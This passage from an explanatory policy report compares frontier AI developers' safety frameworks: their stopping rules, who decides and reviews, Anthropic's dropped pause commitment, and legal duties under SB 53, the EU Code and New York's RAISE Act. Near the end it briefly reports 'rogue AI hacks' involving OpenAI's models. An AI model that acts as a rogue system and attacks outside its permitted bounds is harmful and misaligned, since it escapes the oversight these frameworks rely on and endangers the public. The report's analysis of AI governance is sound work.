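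Pistillo proposes that standards bodies draw up a common list of precursory capabilities for all companies to use. These are the simpler abilities that a model would need before it became dangerous. A common list would make the policies much easier to compare, but a mistake in it would affect every company.

Flexible thresholds don't have to be this vague. OpenAI already specifies the person, the baseline and the result. It could also say in advance how much better novices would have to do with the model than without it, then run an experiment, known as an uplift trial, to measure the difference. Anthropic ran uplift trials for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies it assessed had run one on the flagship model it examined.

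## Stopping rules, oversight and legal force

If a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company is supposed to stop, but companies' promises to do so differ greatly.

### What makes a company stop

The table shows when six companies would halt development, according to the passages that METR quoted in December 2025.

| Company | What triggers the halt | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
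| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A model in training matches or exceeds one that needs the ASL-3 security standard, and the standard isn't in place | Anthropic implements the standard and establishes that it is sufficient |
| OpenAI | A model reaches a Critical threshold | OpenAI has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
| Microsoft | Microsoft identifies a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate | Mitigation practices "evolve to meet the risk" |
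| G42 | G42 can't achieve the level of security that the model needs | Not stated |
| Magic | A model passes the programming benchmarks before tests for dangerous capabilities are ready | The tests are ready |
| NVIDIA | "When necessary" | Not stated |

Anthropic's rule was the most detailed. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the company could first use interim measures that provided the same level of assurance. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any comparable model.

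If "specified" is read literally, OpenAI's rule lets the halt end once the company has written down what adequate safeguards would be, even if it hasn't built them. Another passage requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so OpenAI probably means that they must also be working before the halt ends.

Microsoft's promise is broader because it covers any risk the company identifies while applying its framework. But Microsoft also decides what counts as sufficient mitigation. NVIDIA says it has some way of pausing "when necessary" but doesn't say when it would use it, so its statement is hardly a commitment to halt.

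Google DeepMind's stopping rule changed a lot while METR continued to count it as present. In August 2024, METR quoted the company as saying that if safeguards weren't ready in time, it "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". The second option already let the company avoid a pause, but only if the protocols ensured that no model reached a threshold without appropriate security.

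By December 2025, METR was quoting a passage that gives only examples of when a model's risk is acceptable. These are when the model's security meets the level Google DeepMind recommends, when it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities, or when the company judges that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks. The passage implies that the company wouldn't proceed if the risk were unacceptable, but it contains no explicit promise to stop.

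### Exceptions for what rivals do

If those "other models" include rivals' models, rivals' poor security could justify poor security at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a more direct exception, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

Anthropic's first policy had an exception for extreme emergencies. The company might have loosened its restrictions substantially if, for example, a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that an imminent global catastrophe was likely, and AI could help with defence. Karnofsky (2026) writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that later versions also left room for revision if rivals lacked similar commitments. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea in 2023 and now works at Anthropic.

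Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group, objects to clauses that let a company relax its safety promises if its rivals are less careful. Such a clause weakens a promise just when it becomes harder to keep.

The companies' main reason is that one company stopping on its own may not make anyone safer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, but the company that decides whether it applies also profits from continuing.

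### Who decides and who checks

Senior managers at most of the twelve companies decide whether a model is safe enough. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, after hearing from an internal Safety Advisory Group. Cohere leaves the decision to its chief scientist, and Amazon to its senior leadership. At Naver the board decides. G42 has a special governance board, but all four members are G42 officers.

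Outsiders need a way to find out whether a company followed its policy. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was among the most specific about this. Anthropic planned to commission a third-party review roughly once a year of whether it had met its main procedural commitments, and version 3.4 keeps this plan. The review doesn't cover outcomes, so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had completed a risk assessment while disagreeing with its conclusion. G42 also promises a yearly external review, but mainly of whether its framework is adequate.

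OpenAI's promise of outside review has become weaker. Under the framework METR quoted in August 2024, qualified independent third parties "will" audit OpenAI's test results. Under the current one, third parties evaluate a model's capabilities if OpenAI decides that the model warrants deeper testing and if their help is "available and feasible". METR counts both frameworks as including accountability.

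Some information comes from the companies themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques. It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. In response, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. The lapses were small and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, but outsiders would have had trouble discovering them.

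### How companies change their own rules

A company can also change a rule before breaking it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and the company's leaders decide. At Microsoft, the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes, and the company publishes them "where appropriate". Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Magic's board needs input from outside advisers to raise the company's thresholds. In the passages METR quotes, no outsider has a veto.

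Some revisions are reasonable corrections, but it can be hard to tell which. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to stop, and in the same month it put ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time. It argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one didn't change the risk much. That may well be true, but when a company narrows a standard just as it starts to apply it, readers can't easily rule out that the company would have failed to meet the original version.

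### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. The research organisation GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguards. The change affects future ones. For example, Anthropic now recommends RAND's security level 4 for the whole industry.

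Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite:

- Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
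- It might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. RAND calls its top security level, level 5, "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

The first reason, unclear results, is the weakest argument for dropping a pause. Ambiguity made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act, but under the old policy Anthropic responded to it by applying the stronger safeguards anyway. Competition is a better reason, although Anthropic writes in version 3.4 that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause and others don't, "has not yet arisen".

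Anthropic also reports that the old policy worked as a "forcing function". To comply with it, the company developed better filters for dangerous biological content. It hopes that a published Frontier Safety Roadmap will create similar pressure, but it calls the roadmap's contents public goals rather than hard commitments. The main uncertainty about version 3.0 is probably whether these goals will have the same effect, since a company that misses a goal can still release its model.

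Two promises to delay remain in version 3.4. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them.

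Neither promise applies when Anthropic is in a close race with a careless competitor. Anthropic also no longer promises to pause if a model could help novices make biological weapons, though it says it will maintain or improve its current protections against that risk.

Four smaller updates followed by July 2026, and none restored the old commitment. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which any company can do without a policy. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Versions 3.1, 3.3 and 3.4 revised thresholds. The revision in 3.4 was to the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic admits has "proven difficult to operationalize". That threshold matters more now because it determines which models the promises to delay cover.

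The Risk Reports are the main addition. Anthropic plans to publish one every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and whether their benefits justify the risks. For some models, an outside expert must review the report and publish an assessment. Anthropic's models didn't yet require this in February 2026, but the company was already running trial reviews.

METR doesn't seem to have published a formal response to version 3.0. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* includes remarks by Chris Painter of METR, who liked the emphasis on transparent risk reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without a clear limit could keep finding reasons to accept slightly more risk. Painter also took the change as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models.

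METR then became one of the outside reviewers. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its assessment of what Anthropic's February Risk Report said about automated research. It issued an original and an updated version, and the updated version anticipated revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. External review can therefore improve what a company publishes, but METR has no power to stop a release.

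### What the law requires

Since January 2026, large developers have also had legal obligations. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for staff at AI companies, explains that California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and are legally bound by their commitments in it. The state can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity.

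For a company just above the revenue limit, the maximum fine for one violation is about 0.2% of its annual revenue. That is probably much less than the company would lose by delaying an important model, although fines for several violations could add up, and the publicity might hurt the company more than the fines.

SB 53 also requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, according to the text METR quotes in its December 2025 comparison. The developer can still weaken a promise if it explains why. The quoted passages don't require a pause if safeguards fall short, though a developer must describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively internally. A promise to pause becomes binding if the developer includes one in its framework, which gives developers a reason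 to leave it out.

The EU's rules are stricter about when a company must stop. Under the Code of Practice, a company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, while Meta declined and must show another way that it complies with the AI Act. The Act's safety requirements apply to companies that have used at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver.

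The company still makes that judgement, but it must define measurable risk levels, give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework and explain every update in a changelog. For most new models, it must also bring in independent evaluators. Kodama and Chen expected the European Commission to begin enforcement in August 2026. There is no clear sign of a public case against a frontier developer since then.

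New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company can have violated it yet. It resembles California's SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

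### Which promises are binding

Anthropic has two frameworks, although Kodama and Chen write as if each company had one. The binding text is the newer Frontier Compliance Framework, not the Responsible Scaling Policy, as Anthropic made clear when it introduced the compliance framework. The two documents cover many of the same subjects, including how Anthropic assesses risks, protects model weights and responds to incidents.

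The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was in its voluntary policy. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months, but its 30-day rule applies to the compliance framework, so the change presumably didn't trigger it. Anthropic still published its reasons the same day. It had praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers couldn't quietly abandon their transparency practices, but the law gives much less protection to promises in a separate voluntary document. SB 53 also penalises false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while breaking it might still be liable.

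### Checking whether companies comply

The main criticism of SB 53 is that it lacks a strong means of verification. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, and it must report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. The provisions METR quotes don't require an independent audit, so the state relies heavily on what developers report about themselves.

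Supporters answer that companies aren't the only source of information. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) presented SB 53 as building on a "trust, but verify" approach from a group of experts convened by California's governor. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage risks if they report a serious danger, and California law protects any employee in the state who reports a violation. Someone who works on a model may know about a skipped test that an auditor might miss. Developers must also report critical safety incidents and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

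This is a reasonable answer for violations that employees notice and are willing to report, but it doesn't help much if everyone at the company honestly believes a weak test was good enough. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

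In September 2026, Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't apply to a hack involving OpenAI's models. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 53 after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047, and Wiener called the result a mistake.

California has still taken legal action against OpenAI. In August, the state's attorney general opened a formal investigation into an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 15 November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the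 Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). A company could do what the suit alleges without violating its own framework. There is no clear sign that California has yet fined anyone under SB 53.
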